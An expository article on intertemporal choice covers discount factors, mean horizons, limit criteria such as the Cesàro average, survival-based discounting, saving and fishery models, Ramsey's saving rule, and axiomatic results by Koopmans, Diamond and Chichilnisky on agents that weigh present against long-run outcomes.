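# How agents with long-horizon preferences trade off present and future outcomes

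## What does it mean to care mostly about the long run?

Intertemporal choice is choice between outcomes that arrive at different times. Economists and decision theorists usually model it by giving each future period a weight and assuming that an agent (a person, a firm, a state, or a program that picks actions by their consequences) prefers the course of action with the largest weighted total of benefits. Some agents put nearly all the weight on the coming months or years, while others value the present almost entirely as preparation for later. These weights affect how much agents save, what they give up to stay in existence, which risks they take, and whether they fight their rivals or bargain with them.

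A farmer with a full barn in autumn can eat her grain or save it as seed, which will yield more grain the next year. If she enjoys her meals and also cares how the farm will be doing in fifty years, she is a mixed agent, meaning she values both present and long-run outcomes for their own sake. If she cares only about the state of the farm in fifty years, she is a long-run agent, one whose values concentrate on distant outcomes. She still eats, but her meals have only instrumental value, meaning they matter only because they help bring about something else, in this case by keeping her fit to work. Both kinds of farmer will sow, but they may differ over a midwinter feast that uses up some seed and makes nobody work any better. The mixed agent may well hold the feast because she values the enjoyment itself, but the long-run agent won't if losing the seed leaves the farm any poorer in fifty years.

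### Discount factors and horizons

The standard model adds up utilities, that is, benefits measured on the agent's own scale:

$$U = u_0 + \delta u_1 + \delta^2 u_2 + \dots = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \delta^t u_t$$

The discount factor $\delta$ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that an agent gives to a benefit one period later relative to the same benefit now. A patient agent has a discount factor close to 1, and the higher the factor, the more patient the agent. To cover agents whose weights do not shrink at a constant rate, Quah and Strulovici (2010) use a broader test in *Discounting and Patience in Optimal Stopping and Control Problems*. Under this test, B is more patient than A if the ratio of B's weight on a date to A's weight on the same date never falls as the date moves further into the future.

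The weights $1, \delta, \delta^2, \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\delta)$, the mean horizon. The agent values a benefit of 1 per period forever as much as it would value the same benefit for $1/(1-\delta)$ periods without discounting. The first $n$ periods account for a share $1-\delta^n$ of the total weight.

| Discount factor | Mean horizon (periods) | Periods until the weight halves | Share of weight on the first 100 periods |
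|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | about 7 | over 99.9% |
| 0.99 | 100 | about 69 | 63% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | about 693 | 9.5% |

Raising the discount factor slightly, from 0.99 to 0.999, shifts more than half of the agent's total concern from the first hundred periods to later ones. *The Cesàro average criterion on infinite utility streams and its extensions* (Nakamura, 2025) shows that at a discount of 1% per period, a factor of about 0.99, utility 100 periods away counts for about 37% of its actual value.

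In the late 1600s, the French military engineer Vauban noticed that his countrymen were overcutting their forests. He estimated that a replanted forest begins to yield after slightly less than a hundred years and yields fully only after two hundred. As Khan and Stinchcombe (2014) retell it in *Patient Preferences, Intergenerational Equity and the Precautionary Principle*, he concluded that no private owner could have so long a horizon and that planting fell to the government and the church. For example, for an owner with a yearly discount factor of 0.95, timber worth 1 in year 200 counts today for about 1/28,500. With a factor of 0.999, it counts for 0.82. Vauban added up costs and benefits without discounting, assuming that society would still be there to enjoy the trees.

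Whether a high discount factor implies a long horizon depends on the length of each period and the length of the future. A factor of 0.999 per day is about 0.69 per year, which is rather impatient. If a society will last 20,000 periods and its planner has a discount factor of 0.999 per period, the first half of its history gets over 99.99% of the weight. Khan and Stinchcombe (2023), in *Intergenerational equity and sustainability*, build a limiting version of this example, in which the discount factor rises to 1 but the future lengthens even faster. They use it to argue that even such discounting is open to the charge of the economist Frank Ramsey, who in 1928 called the practice "ethically indefensible". Much of this literature is about what a society ought to want, but the formulas describe an agent's actual values just as well.

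### Long-run values without a discount factor

A modeller can also let utility depend only on the state at one distant date, $U = V(x_T)$, where $x_T$ is the stock of grain, capital or territory at date $T$. Earlier outcomes then matter only as means to that final state. Radner (1961), in *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal with Regard only to Final States*, studied a closed economy with constant returns to scale under this assumption. He found that, under certain conditions, every optimal path must stay close to balanced growth, in which all stocks grow at a common rate, except for a limited number of periods that does not depend on the path's length. On a long path, the agent therefore spends most of its time near balanced growth, whatever final stocks it prefers.

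The model's weakness is that it gives no weight to anything after $T$. A farmer who cares only about the barn's condition in year fifty will, in year forty-nine, neglect all work that pays off only in year fifty-one. Setting $T$ far in the future mostly hides this problem. The reference text *Optimal Growth* explains that, in standard growth models, the best finite-horizon path becomes more like the best infinite-horizon path as $T$ increases.

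Limit criteria avoid naming a date. The best known is the long-run average, or Cesàro average:

$$\lim_{T\to\infty} \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} u_t$$

The long-run average is closely related to discounting. Marinacci (1998), in *An Axiomatic Approach to Complete Patience and Time Invariance*, states the classical theorem: for a bounded stream of utilities, the long-run average exists exactly when the discounted sum, multiplied by $1-\delta$, converges as the discount factor $\delta$ rises to 1, and the two values are then equal. For some streams, neither limit exists. Marinacci's example is two 1s, four 0s, eight 1s and so on, with each run twice as long as the one before, so the running average keeps swinging between roughly one third and two thirds. The usual solution is to take the limit inferior, the lowest level to which the running average keeps returning, which is one third here. This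 is a pessimistic way to evaluate such streams, and Marinacci calls it "rather crude".

In a 2014 draft, Khan and Stinchcombe define preferences as patient if the agent is indifferent between any two streams that differ in only finitely many periods. Marinacci calls this time invariance and uses "complete patience" to mean equal weight on all periods. An agent with a discount factor below 1 never meets Khan and Stinchcombe's condition, because an extra unit today always adds something to its discounted sum. An agent that goes by the long-run average does meet it, because a fixed gain divided by the number of periods $T$ shrinks to zero as $T$ grows.

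Take a stream of utilities that always lie between 4 and 7, and compare it with the same stream preceded by $F$ periods of 0 or by $F$ periods of 9. Khan and Stinchcombe point out that an agent that is patient in this strict sense ranks all three streams equal, however large $F$ is. A million years of famine or plenty at the start would make no difference to it. It also has no reason to refuse the midwinter feast if the farm eventually recovers completely, because it refuses only what lowers the long-run level of utility. Khan and Stinchcombe grant that one can be very uncomfortable with this, "especially if one belongs to the first F generations".

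Under other limit criteria, the famine does affect the ranking. Overtaking criteria compare running totals and rank higher the stream whose total eventually stays ahead. Another rule uses the limit of the difference between two discounted sums as $\delta$ rises to 1. It ranks the stream with the 9s highest and the one with the 0s lowest, but if two streams consist of independent random draws with the same mean, it almost surely leaves them unranked.

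Peter Diamond proved in 1965 that some such loss is unavoidable, because no continuous ranking of infinite streams can both treat any two generations alike and prefer a stream whenever somebody gains and nobody loses. According to Nakamura, overtaking criteria give up continuity or the ability to compare every pair of streams. He keeps both and weakens the demand about gains, so that a stream is sure to rank higher only if every generation gains by at least some fixed amount. Khan and Stinchcombe defend a similar concession in *Planning for the long run* (2018). Their criteria respond to gains unless the gainers are a vanishing share of everyone who will ever live.

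These differences can change what an agent does. In an example that Khan and Stinchcombe take from the game theorists Lehrer and Sorin, an agent can wait for $n$ periods, collect 1 per period for the next $n$, and then get nothing. An agent that knows it has $T$ periods waits until about halfway and averages one half. A discounting agent does best to wait until its weight on the current period falls to one half, which takes about 693 periods at $\delta = 0.999$. Its normalised value is close to one quarter for any $\delta$ near 1. Every plan has a long-run average of 0, because the payments either stop or never start, so an agent that uses this average has no reason to prefer one plan to another. The classical theorem does not rule out this disagreement, because it concerns one fixed stream and here the best stream changes with $\delta$. The difficulty does not arise in problems where the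 agent can get from any position to any other within a fixed number of steps.

A mixed agent needs a formula with two parts. Drugeon and Ha-Huy (2018), in *Towards a Decomposition for the Future*, write one down:

$$I = (1-\chi)\,(1-\delta)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\delta^t u_t \;+\; \chi \liminf_{t\to\infty} u_t$$

The first part is ordinary discounting. The second is again a limit inferior, but of the utilities themselves rather than their running average, so it depends only on the lowest level to which utility keeps returning, however late. Its weight is $\chi$, between 0 and 1. For example, an agent with $\delta = 0.9$ is offered a feast worth 10 now, but accepting it causes a permanent loss that begins in a hundred years. With $\chi = 0$, the agent accepts unless the loss exceeds some 37,000 units a year. With $\chi = 1/2$, it declines if the loss exceeds about 1 unit a year, and with $\chi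 = 1$, it declines if there is any permanent loss. If the loss begins in a thousand years instead, the mixed agent's threshold hardly changes, but the pure discounter's is far higher and grows without bound as the delay increases. No single discount factor below 1 reproduces this pattern.

### Discounting as the chance of lasting

An agent can discount the future without preferring the present at all. Suppose that it values every period equally, but that its project, or its world, ends after some random last period $T$. It wants the largest expected total of utilities up to the end. Khan and Stinchcombe calculate this total in two ways. Written row by row, with one row for each possible end, it is the sum of

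$$\begin{aligned}
&P(T=0)\cdot u_0\\
&P(T=1)\cdot (u_0+u_1)\\
&P(T=2)\cdot (u_0+u_1+u_2)\\
&\;\;\vdots
\end{aligned}$$

Now read down the columns. The term $u_0$ stands in every row, $u_1$ in every row from $T=1$ on, and $u_t$ in every row from $T=t$ on. The probabilities of those rows add up to $P(T\ge t)$, and therefore

$$E\sum_{t=0}^{T}u_t=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}P(T\ge t)\,u_t$$

The weight on a period is the probability that the agent or its project lasts until then. The hazard rate is the probability that it ends in a given period, if it has lasted until then. With a constant hazard rate $h$, the probability of lasting until $t$ is $(1-h)^t$, so the expected total is the discounted sum with $\delta = 1-h$. The expected number of periods is $1/h = 1/(1-\delta)$, which is again the mean horizon. Dividing the weights by this number turns them into shares. If $T$ is the last period and the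 count starts at period 0, the divisor is $E[T]+1$. Other assumptions about the end date give other weights. For example, if the end is certain to come after period $n$, every period up to and including $n$ gets equal weight and later periods get none.

An observer who sees only how the agent trades off one year against another therefore cannot tell whether it discounts the future because it purely prefers the present or because it risks ending. An agent with no such preference and a 1% risk of ending each period makes the same trade-offs as an agent with no such risk and a discount factor of 0.99. If an agent has both, the factors multiply to $0.99 \times 0.99$, or about 0.98, and the mean horizon shrinks to about 50 periods.

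The two agents' preferences differ once someone can change the hazard. Halving the hazard from 1% to 0.5% per period doubles the expected number of periods from 100 to 200 and, at a constant positive utility, doubles the expected total as well. Khan and Stinchcombe warn that the long-run average does not show this gain, because it divides each total by the expected number of periods. When an action changes the end date, the agent has to compare totals rather than averages.

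### What is easily mistaken for a long-run preference

People often confuse a preference for later outcomes with the ability to plan far ahead, a long expected life, or concern for the world rather than oneself. An agent can have any of these without the others.

An agent's preference horizon is how far ahead outcomes still carry appreciable weight in its values, and the mean horizon is one measure of it. How far ahead the agent can plan is a separate matter of skill. A chess master looks many moves ahead to win this evening, while a grandfather may care deeply about his grandchildren's old age and have no idea what would help. From outside, an agent that cannot foresee anything beyond ten years looks much like one that does not care what happens after that. Quah and Strulovici separate values from foresight by comparing two agents with the same changing discount weights, which will lead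 their later selves to disagree with their present plans. The sophisticated agent foresees this disagreement and the naive agent does not. Although their values are the same, the naive agent never ends a project sooner than the sophisticated one.

A long preference horizon is also not the same as a preference for delay. Quah and Strulovici prove that the more patient of two agents stops a project later, provided that stopping carries no penalty. If there is a penalty, the more patient agent can stop first. For example, if a chore gets 3% worse every year and has to be done by some final date, an agent that discounts at 5% a year puts it off to the last day, while an agent that discounts at 1% does it immediately.

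Expected lifetime matters through the survival probabilities, which depend on whose survival is in question. Someone who values only her own experiences and faces a 2% yearly risk of death has a mean horizon of 50 years. If she cares about humanity, and humanity faces a yearly risk of 0.1%, her mean horizon is 1,000 years, and her own risk of death does not affect how she weights future outcomes. Discounting for the risk of humanity's extinction is called extinction discounting, a term that appears in the title of Chichilnisky, Hammond and Stern (2020), *Fundamental Utilitarianism and Intergenerational Equity with Extinction Discounting*. Drugeon and Ha-Huy describe a model by Lapied and Renault in which all of a decision maker's options lie beyond her own lifetime. From some remote date on, she no longer trades off earlier outcomes against later ones.

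A long life does not require long-run wishes. The forum post *Humans are not agents* describes a hypothetical person who would prefer not to live past a hundred but who, every year, wants to be alive the next year. If she gets each yearly wish, she lives forever, contrary to her only long-run preference.

Agents that care about the long run can differ in whom they want to benefit. Khan and Stinchcombe call preferences equitable when they are indifferent to which people receive the benefits, and patient when they are indifferent to when the benefits arrive. In models where each period is a new generation, the two nearly coincide, since moving a benefit in time also moves it to other people. A single long-lived agent can have one without the other. A miser who wants to be rich in sixty years may have the same discount factor as someone who plants oaks for strangers, but the miser must still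 be alive in sixty years, while the planter needs to stay alive only as long as nobody else would look after the trees.

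## How much present benefit does a long-run agent give up?

The simplest case is a saver who lives off a single stock of wealth. Each unit that she leaves unspent becomes $R$ units in the next period, so if she has wealth $W_t$ and consumes $c_t$, she goes on with

$$W_{t+1} = R\,(W_t - c_t)$$

If the agent's utility is the logarithm of her consumption $c$, a small increase in consumption adds $1/c$ per unit, so it is worth half as much to her when she consumes twice as much.

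Suppose she consumes slightly less now, by an amount $\varepsilon$, and spends the proceeds in the next period. She loses $\varepsilon/c_t$ and gains $\delta R\varepsilon/c_{t+1}$. On her best plan neither this shift nor the reverse one can pay, so the two amounts are equal and $c_{t+1} = \delta R\,c_t$. Her consumption in period $t$ is therefore $(\delta R)^t c_0$. To pay for it she must set aside $\delta^t c_0$ today, since that sum grows by $R$ each period. The sums for all periods must add up to her wealth:

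$$c_0\,(1+\delta+\delta^2+\dots) = \frac{c_0}{1-\delta} = W_0, \qquad\text{so}\qquad c_0 = (1-\delta)\,W_0$$

The same argument applies in every later period. She always consumes a share $1-\delta$ of her wealth, which is her wealth divided by her mean horizon, and the rest grows so that her wealth changes by the factor $\delta R$ per period. As an illustration, take two savers who each start with 100 and earn 5% per period ($R = 1.05$):

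| Period | Consumption, δ = 0.90 | Consumption, δ = 0.99 | Wealth, δ = 0.90 | Wealth, δ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1 | 100 | 100 |
| 25 | 2.4 | 2.6 | 24 | 263 |
| 50 | 0.59 | 6.9 | 5.9 | 694 |
| 100 | 0.035 | 48 | 0.35 | 4,813 |

The more patient saver at first consumes a tenth as much as the other, but she consumes more from period 25 on. After 100 periods she has about 48 times her original wealth, while the other has almost nothing left. A saver with $\delta R = 1$, which here means a discount factor of about 0.952, would consume 4.76 every period and keep her wealth constant.

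Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, found the same dividing line in continuous time. An agent that discounts utility at a higher rate than the interest rate uses up its capital, and its consumption falls towards subsistence. Ramsey conjectured from this that thrifty families would end up rich and improvident ones poor.

A saver with a discount factor of 0.999 would begin by consuming 0.1. At a discount factor of exactly 1, she would consume nothing in any period under the formula, which is the worst plan available to her. This problem arises partly because her wealth earns 5% however large it gets.

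### The fishery and the golden rule

In a fishery, returns fall as the stock grows. Let $e$ be the stock that the owner leaves in the water after the catch, and suppose that it grows by the next period to

$$f(e) = e + 0.5\,e\left(1-\frac{e}{100}\right)$$

A small stock grows by nearly half each period, while a stock of 100 does not grow at all. If the owner leaves one more fish, she loses a fish today and can catch $f'(e)$ more in the next period. Once the catch has settled at a constant level, a fish adds the same utility in either period, so she has no reason to change the stock when

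$$\delta f'(e) = 1, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad f'(e) = 1/\delta$$

Here $f'(e) = 1.5 - e/100$, which gives $e = 150 - 100/\delta$.

| Discount factor | Stock left in the water | Catch per period |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 12.5 |
| 0.95 | 44.7 | 12.4 |
| 0.9 | 38.9 | 11.9 |
| 0.8 | 25 | 9.4 |
| 2/3 or below | 0 | 0 |

With a discount factor of 2/3 or less, the owner runs the stock down to nothing, because even the last fish would yield at most 1.5 fish in the next period, which she values at no more than 1 fish now. The top row is the golden rule, the level of investment that gives the highest sustainable consumption. The shape of the owner's utility function affects how fast she approaches the final stock, but not its size.

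Ray (2010), in *The Phelps–Koopmans theorem and optimality*, calls the resting point of a discounting agent a "modified" golden rule, which lies below the golden rule. Koopmans (1975), in his Nobel lecture, *Concepts of Optimality and Their Uses*, describes the same rule in continuous time, where the slope of net output equals the discount rate. If the economy starts with little capital, a lower discount rate means less consumption now and in the near future, and permanently more later. With a positive rate, distant generations don't reach that higher level because the present would have to give up too much. Koopmans thought this "Perhaps a pity, but not a sin."

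Ekeland and Sumaila conclude in *Sustainable fisheries management* that a manager who wants to be fair to later generations should subtract the population's rate of renewal from the discount rate. If that lowered the discount rate from 5% to 3% per period, the stock left in this fishery would rise from 45 to 47.

Patience never justifies leaving more than 50 forever. An owner who always leaves 60 catches 12 per period. If she cuts the stock to 50, she catches 22 once and 12.5 in every later period, so she gains at every date. A long-run agent that kept its stock above the golden-rule level would give up present benefits without gaining any later ones.

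Moving up to the golden rule means giving up some catch at first. Suppose the owner has been leaving 25 and catching 9.4 per period. If she stops fishing for two periods and catches only 8.1 in the third, she can leave 50 and catch 12.5 per period from then on. She gives up about 20 units of catch and then gains 3.1 per period, so she is ahead after ten periods. If each unit of catch counts as one unit of utility, an owner with $\delta = 0.8$ values the loss at 17.7 and the gain at 8.0, so she keeps leaving 25. At $\delta = 0.9$ the loss is 18.9 and the gain is 22.8, so she would rather move to 50 than stay at 25, though she would do better still by stopping at 39.

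Khan and Stinchcombe prove that, in fisheries of this kind, an agent whose preferences are equitable between generations and patient in the strict sense they define gets golden-rule utility from any positive starting stock, provided that chance cannot wipe out the stock. In their proof, the agent catches nothing until the stock reaches the golden-rule level, which takes a finite number of periods, and then takes the golden-rule catch forever.

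In the illustrative fishery, an owner who starts with a stock of 1 must go eleven periods without a catch. Those periods carry about 69% of the total weight at $\delta = 0.9$, 10.5% at 0.99 and 1.1% at 0.999. As $\delta$ approaches 1, their share falls to zero and the value of the whole plan rises to that of the golden-rule catch. The agent cannot do better on average, because a larger catch takes fish that would have more than replaced themselves.

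The result determines the level of utility the agent reaches in the long run but not how soon, because a finite delay makes no difference to the agent. An agent with a discount factor just below 1 gets almost the same long-run catch and also has a reason to reach it sooner.

A discount factor close to 1 does not always protect a resource. *The axiomatic approach to the ranking of infinite streams* (Lauwers, 2014) gives the example of a forest that every generation can use sparingly for a utility of 0.25 each. Alternatively, $n$ generations can hold back and receive 0.1 each, and the next $n$ generations can cut at full capacity and receive 1 each, after which the forest is gone.

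With $z = \delta^n$, the discounted value of the second plan, multiplied by $1-\delta$, is $0.1 + 0.9z - z^2$. This reaches 0.3025 at $z = 0.45$, which is more than 0.25, so a discounting agent destroys the forest even if its discount factor is very high. It does so after about 160 periods with a discount factor of 0.99 and after about 1,600 with 0.999. An agent that goes by the long-run average keeps the forest, because the average of the second plan is 0. Greater patience only delays the loss of the forest, which is permanent, whereas the owner of the fishery can rebuild any positive stock.

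### When waiting always pays

Suppose an agent can hold a single feast on a date of its choice, and its utility equals the amount it eats. It has 100 units of food, which grow by 5% per period until the feast. The agent's present value for a feast in period $t$ is $100\,(1.05\,\delta)^t$, where $\delta$ is its discount factor. If $\delta$ is above about 0.952, this value rises with every period of delay, so no date is best. An agent that keeps postponing for this reason never eats, which leaves it worse off than if it had feasted on any date.

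An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 has this problem just as much as one that does not discount. The problem depends on whether the gain from waiting exceeds the loss from discounting.

The overtaking criterion, which compares undiscounted running totals, might give a best date. Lauwers traces it to Atsumi and von Weizsäcker, who both published it in 1965. It works well in the fishery. Closing the fishery for two periods to reach the golden rule is better than catching 9.4 forever, because its total pulls ahead after ten periods and stays ahead. Keeping the fishery closed for another century is worse, because the total never makes up the lost catch.

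The criterion does not help with the feast. A feast in period 11 overtakes one in period 10, a feast in period 12 overtakes that one, and so on without end. It also leaves some pairs of streams unranked. Compare

$$(1,0,2,0,2,0,\dots)\qquad\text{and}\qquad(0,2,0,2,0,2,\dots)$$

The total that is ahead changes every period, so neither stays ahead. An overtaking optimum may not exist even in growth models with diminishing returns. Fabbri, Faggian and Freni (2016) recall in *Non-Existence of Optimal Programs in Continuous Time* that existence cannot be proved in general if several capital stocks satisfy the golden rule, and that having only one such stock does not guarantee it.

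Population growth can bring the feast problem back into an economy with falling returns. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning* (1965), Koopmans studied a planner who adds up the utility of consumption per head. He found that zero is the lowest discount rate at which a best path exists. A zero rate no longer works if the population is growing and the planner multiplies each generation's utility by its size, so that every person counts equally. Koopmans explains in his Nobel lecture that if the population grows by 3% a year, the discount rate has to be at least 3%.

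*Population, Impartiality and Sustainability in the Neoclassical Growth Model* (Shiell, 2005) explains why. Saving earns a return and also allows a later generation to run down the capital in a splurge. The later the splurge, the more people take part in it, so delaying it further is always better, and in the limit the planner saves everything. Koopmans called this "the paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge" and concluded that the open-endedness of the future puts "mathematical limits on the autonomy of ethical thought".

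### What brings back a best plan

Ramsey wanted to know how much of its income a nation should save if it gives all generations equal weight. He assumed that enjoyment has a ceiling, which he called bliss, and that the nation can reach it or come ever closer. Because the total of all future enjoyment is infinite, he instead added up the amount by which enjoyment falls short of bliss over time. A good plan keeps this total shortfall finite, and the best plan minimizes it.

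The economist John Maynard Keynes gave him a short argument for the resulting rule. Suppose the nation ought to save $z$ pounds this year and saves one pound less. It then reaches every later stage of its plan $1/z$ of a year late. It loses $1/z$ of a year of bliss and has that much more time at its present level of enjoyment, so the delay costs it $(B - U)/z$, where $B$ is bliss and $U$ is present enjoyment. On the best plan this equals $u$, the utility of one more pound of consumption, and therefore

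$$z \cdot u = B - U$$

Ramsey applied this rule to a family with an income of £500, using an invented scale on which consumption of £200 gives a utility of 3 and bliss is 8. If the family consumes £200, another pound of consumption adds about 1/60 to its utility. Saving the other £300 then satisfies the rule, because $300/60 = 5 = 8-3$. The family should therefore save three fifths of its income, which Ramsey remarked is far more than anyone would normally suggest. According to *Ramsey's theory of National Saving* (Gaspard, 2009), few of the Cambridge economists of the 1930s were convinced, and economists forgot his paper for about thirty-five years.

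Under Ramsey's rule, how much a nation should save out of a given income does not depend on the rate of interest, provided the rate isn't zero. A higher rate moves the nation toward bliss faster. Ramsey considered the model's most serious omission to be wars and earthquakes, because they can destroy the savings themselves as well as the interest.

A ceiling on utility also helps the saver with constant returns. Let $\alpha$ measure how sharply her utility curves, so that doubling her consumption divides the value of an extra unit by $2^\alpha$. The logarithm is the case $\alpha = 1$. The same argument as before gives

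$$c_{t+1} = (\delta R)^{1/\alpha}c_t \qquad\text{and}\qquad c_0 = W_0\left(1-\delta^{1/\alpha}R^{\,1/\alpha-1}\right)$$

A best plan exists if the bracket is positive. With wealth of 100 and a return of 5%, consumption in the first period is:

| Curvature α | δ = 0.90 | δ = 0.99 | δ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 15 | no best plan | no best plan |
| 1 (logarithm) | 10 | 1 | no best plan |
| 2 | 7.4 | 2.9 | 2.4 |
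| 4 | 6.1 | 3.8 | 3.6 |

When $\alpha$ is above 1, utility approaches a ceiling as consumption grows, and an agent that doesn't discount the future has a best plan. It expects to be richer later, when an extra unit of consumption will be worth less to it, so beyond some point saving more isn't worthwhile. Ramsey worked out this case in continuous time, where the agent saves a share $1/\alpha$ of its interest income whatever the interest rate. That share is half at $\alpha = 2$ and a quarter at $\alpha = 4$.

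The table also shows that it is hard to infer patience from thrift. A saver who gives all periods equal weight but has $\alpha = 4$ initially consumes more than three times as much as a saver with logarithmic utility ($\alpha = 1$) and a discount factor of 0.99. Patience affects present consumption much less when $\alpha$ is 4 than when it is 1.

An end date works for any curvature, but the outcome then depends heavily on the date. If a logarithmic saver lives for exactly 100 periods and weights them equally, she sets aside 1 for each. She consumes 1 at first, like the saver with $\delta = 0.99$ and no end date, and then 5% more each period. She consumes about 125 in the last period and has nothing left. With 1,000 periods to live, she would start at 0.1. Ramsey similarly describes a person with a long but finite life as first saving and later "splashing", apart from whatever he wants to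 leave to his heirs. Koopmans thought such a plan irrational for a society, since consumption is concentrated just before an arbitrarily chosen date.

When growth has a limit, a best plan exists again even without an end date. In the fishery, for example, waiting brings no further gain once the stock has reached 50. A resource that does not grow at all can also leave an agent without a best plan. If the agent has a fixed store of food, does not discount the future, and gets zero utility from eating nothing and less added utility from each extra unit, it can always do better by spreading the food over more periods and eating less in each.

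A model in Koopmans's lecture removes this difficulty by assuming that people need a minimum amount of the resource each period to survive, and that utility is zero at that amount. An agent that does not discount then chooses the constant level of consumption that gives the most utility per unit of the resource. For example, if the minimum is 1, utility is the logarithm of consumption, and the store is 1,000, this agent consumes about 2.72 per period and the store lasts about 368 periods. An agent with a discount factor of 0.99 reduces its consumption over time from nearly 13 to 2.72, and runs out after about 154 periods.

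### Why some impatience is hard to avoid

These examples might suggest that a better criterion would let an agent weigh all periods equally in every situation. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, showed that a few simple postulates about preferences over an infinite future already imply impatience, at least for broad classes of consumption programmes. Lauwers sets out a version of 1972 with five postulates:

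- Small changes in a stream never cause a jump in its ranking.
- Consumption in the first period can make a difference.
- Trade-offs among some periods do not depend on what happens in the others.
- If two streams start with the same period, dropping it and moving everything else forward leaves their ranking unchanged.
- A stream with at least as much in every period is at least as good.

Any complete ranking of bounded streams that meets all five postulates can be represented by a discounted sum with a discount factor strictly between 0 and 1. An agent that ranks streams by their long-run average violates the second postulate, because no single period affects that average.

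A short example from Lauwers shows how equal treatment comes into conflict with other plausible demands. Take the streams

$$\begin{aligned} a &= (1,0,1,0,1,0,\dots)\\ b &= (0,1,1,0,1,0,\dots)\\ c &= (0,1,0,1,0,1,\dots)\end{aligned}$$

Swapping the first two entries of $a$ gives $b$, and swapping every neighbouring pair gives $c$. If such swaps make no difference to an agent, it ranks all three streams equal. Both $b$ and $c$ begin with 0, and if the passage of time alone doesn't alter the agent's ranking, they remain equal after that 0 is dropped. Dropping it turns $c$ into $a$ and $b$ into $(1,1,0,1,0,1,\dots)$, so the agent must rank this new stream equal to $a$ and hence to $c$. But the new stream has more than $c$ in the first period and the same in all others, so an agent that values every gain must prefer it to $c$.

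A discounter and the overtaking criterion both avoid the contradiction by ranking $a$ above $c$. The overtaking criterion does so because the running total of $a$ is never lower than that of $c$ and is higher in alternate periods. Lauwers regards this kind of preference as a form of impatience, so even a rule without a discount factor can slightly favour earlier benefits.

*The Evaluation of Infinite Utility Streams* (Diamond 1965) shows that no complete, continuous ranking can count every gain and treat generations equally, even if equal treatment only means that swapping two generations makes no difference. Diamond credited the result to Menahem Yaari. Continuity is the most technical of these requirements, so later authors asked whether the impossibility depended on it. Lars-Gunnar Svensson proved in 1980 that a complete ranking can meet the other two requirements without full continuity.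 Lauwers and William Zame then showed that no such ranking can be written down explicitly, so an agent could not use one as a rule for choosing.

These theorems concern rankings of every conceivable stream, but an agent needs to rank only the streams it can bring about. They also don't determine how impatient an agent must be, because Koopmans's postulates allow any discount factor below 1. In the fishery, raising the discount factor from 0.999 to 0.999999 changes the stock the owner eventually leaves in the water from 49.9 to 50.0. For the logarithmic saver with wealth of 100, the same change cuts first-period consumption from 0.1 to 0.0001.

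## How does an agent behave that values both the present and the long run?

A mixed agent has to divide its means between two things that it values for their own sake. In the simplest model it has wealth $W$, spends $c$ on the present and invests the rest, which grows by the factor $R$ and goes to the long run. The agent maximises

$$a\ln c + b\,R\,(W-c)$$

where $a$ and $b$ are its weights on the present and the long run. One more unit spent on the present adds $a/c$, which falls as spending rises, while one more unit invested always adds $bR$. The agent therefore spends on the present until the two are equal, at

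$$c = \frac{a}{bR}$$

and invests everything beyond that. Suppose this fixed amount is 5. With a wealth of 10 the agent invests half, and with a wealth of 1,000 it invests 99.5%. Its values are the same in both cases, but as it gets richer it comes to act like a long-run agent.

Now suppose the long-run term is logarithmic instead, so the agent maximises $a\,c + b\ln\big(R(W-c)\big)$. A unit spent on the present always adds $a$, and a unit invested adds $b/(W-c)$. The agent therefore invests the fixed amount $b/a$, whatever the return, and spends the rest. If both terms are logarithmic, it divides its wealth between the present and the long run in the fixed proportion $a:b$. The table shows the share of wealth that goes to the long run, with fixed amounts of 5 and, in the last column, equal weights.

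| Wealth | Logarithm on the present | Logarithm on the long run | Logarithm on both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| 10 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 100 | 95% | 5% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 0.5% | 50% |

An agent's behaviour depends on which value has faster diminishing returns, as well as on the weights. At a wealth of 1,000, doubling the weight on the long run raises the long-run share from 99.5% to 99.75% if the present is valued logarithmically and the long run linearly, and from 0.5% to 1% if the reverse is true. The difference in diminishing returns also matters when neither value is linear. If doubling present spending divides the value of a further unit by four, while doubling investment only halves it, an agent with equal weights invests the square of what it spends. It then invests 4 out of 6 units of wealth, 100 out of 110, and 10,000 out of 10,100.

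When a mixed agent, one that values both the present and the long run, is rich and its present wants are nearly satisfied, it puts every extra unit into the long run. A pure long-run agent does the same, so their use of a windfall doesn't reveal which is which. If they lose most of their wealth and fall below 5, the mixed agent stops investing, while the long-run agent still invests whatever it doesn't need to keep itself working.

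### Chichilnisky's two axioms

The allocation model has only one present and one long run. In *An axiomatic approach to sustainable development*, the economist Chichilnisky (1996) derived a two-part formula for an endless stream of periods from two axioms. She was studying fairness between generations, but in *What Is Sustainable Development* (1997) she notes that the periods can equally belong to one agent that lives forever.

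- *No dictatorship of the present.* The present dictates if, whenever the agent prefers one stream to another, there is some date after which no change to either stream can reverse the preference.
- *No dictatorship of the future.* The future dictates if no change to the early periods can reverse a preference, however many of them change.

Every discounted sum breaks the axiom about the present. With utilities between 0 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.99, the periods from about 530 on have a total weight of less than one half. If one stream's discounted total exceeds another's by 1, it therefore still ranks higher even if all its utilities from then on are changed to 0 and the other stream's to 1. The long-run average and the limit inferior break the axiom about the future.

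Chichilnisky also requires a complete ranking that rises whenever any one period improves. Her solution is to add the two dictatorships together:

$$\sum_{t}\lambda_t u_t \;+\; \phi(u)$$

The weights $\lambda_t$ are positive and have a finite sum, as in discounting. The term $\phi$ depends only on the far end of the stream, and in her main example it is a positive multiple of the limit whenever the stream has one. She proves that every continuous ranking that satisfies her axioms has this two-part form if the trade-off between two periods does not depend on how much utility they already have.

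Drugeon and Ha-Huy derive a two-part formula with the same structure. They start from the agent's overall ranking of streams and ask when it splits into separate rankings of the close and the distant future. A distant-future ranking requires that, when any stream is compared with a constant one, the agent prefers one tail to the other far enough out, up to an arbitrarily small margin, no matter what came before. A close-future ranking requires the same of the streams' beginnings, no matter what comes after. If both conditions hold, together with some standard requirements, the value of a stream is a weighted average of its close value and its distant value.

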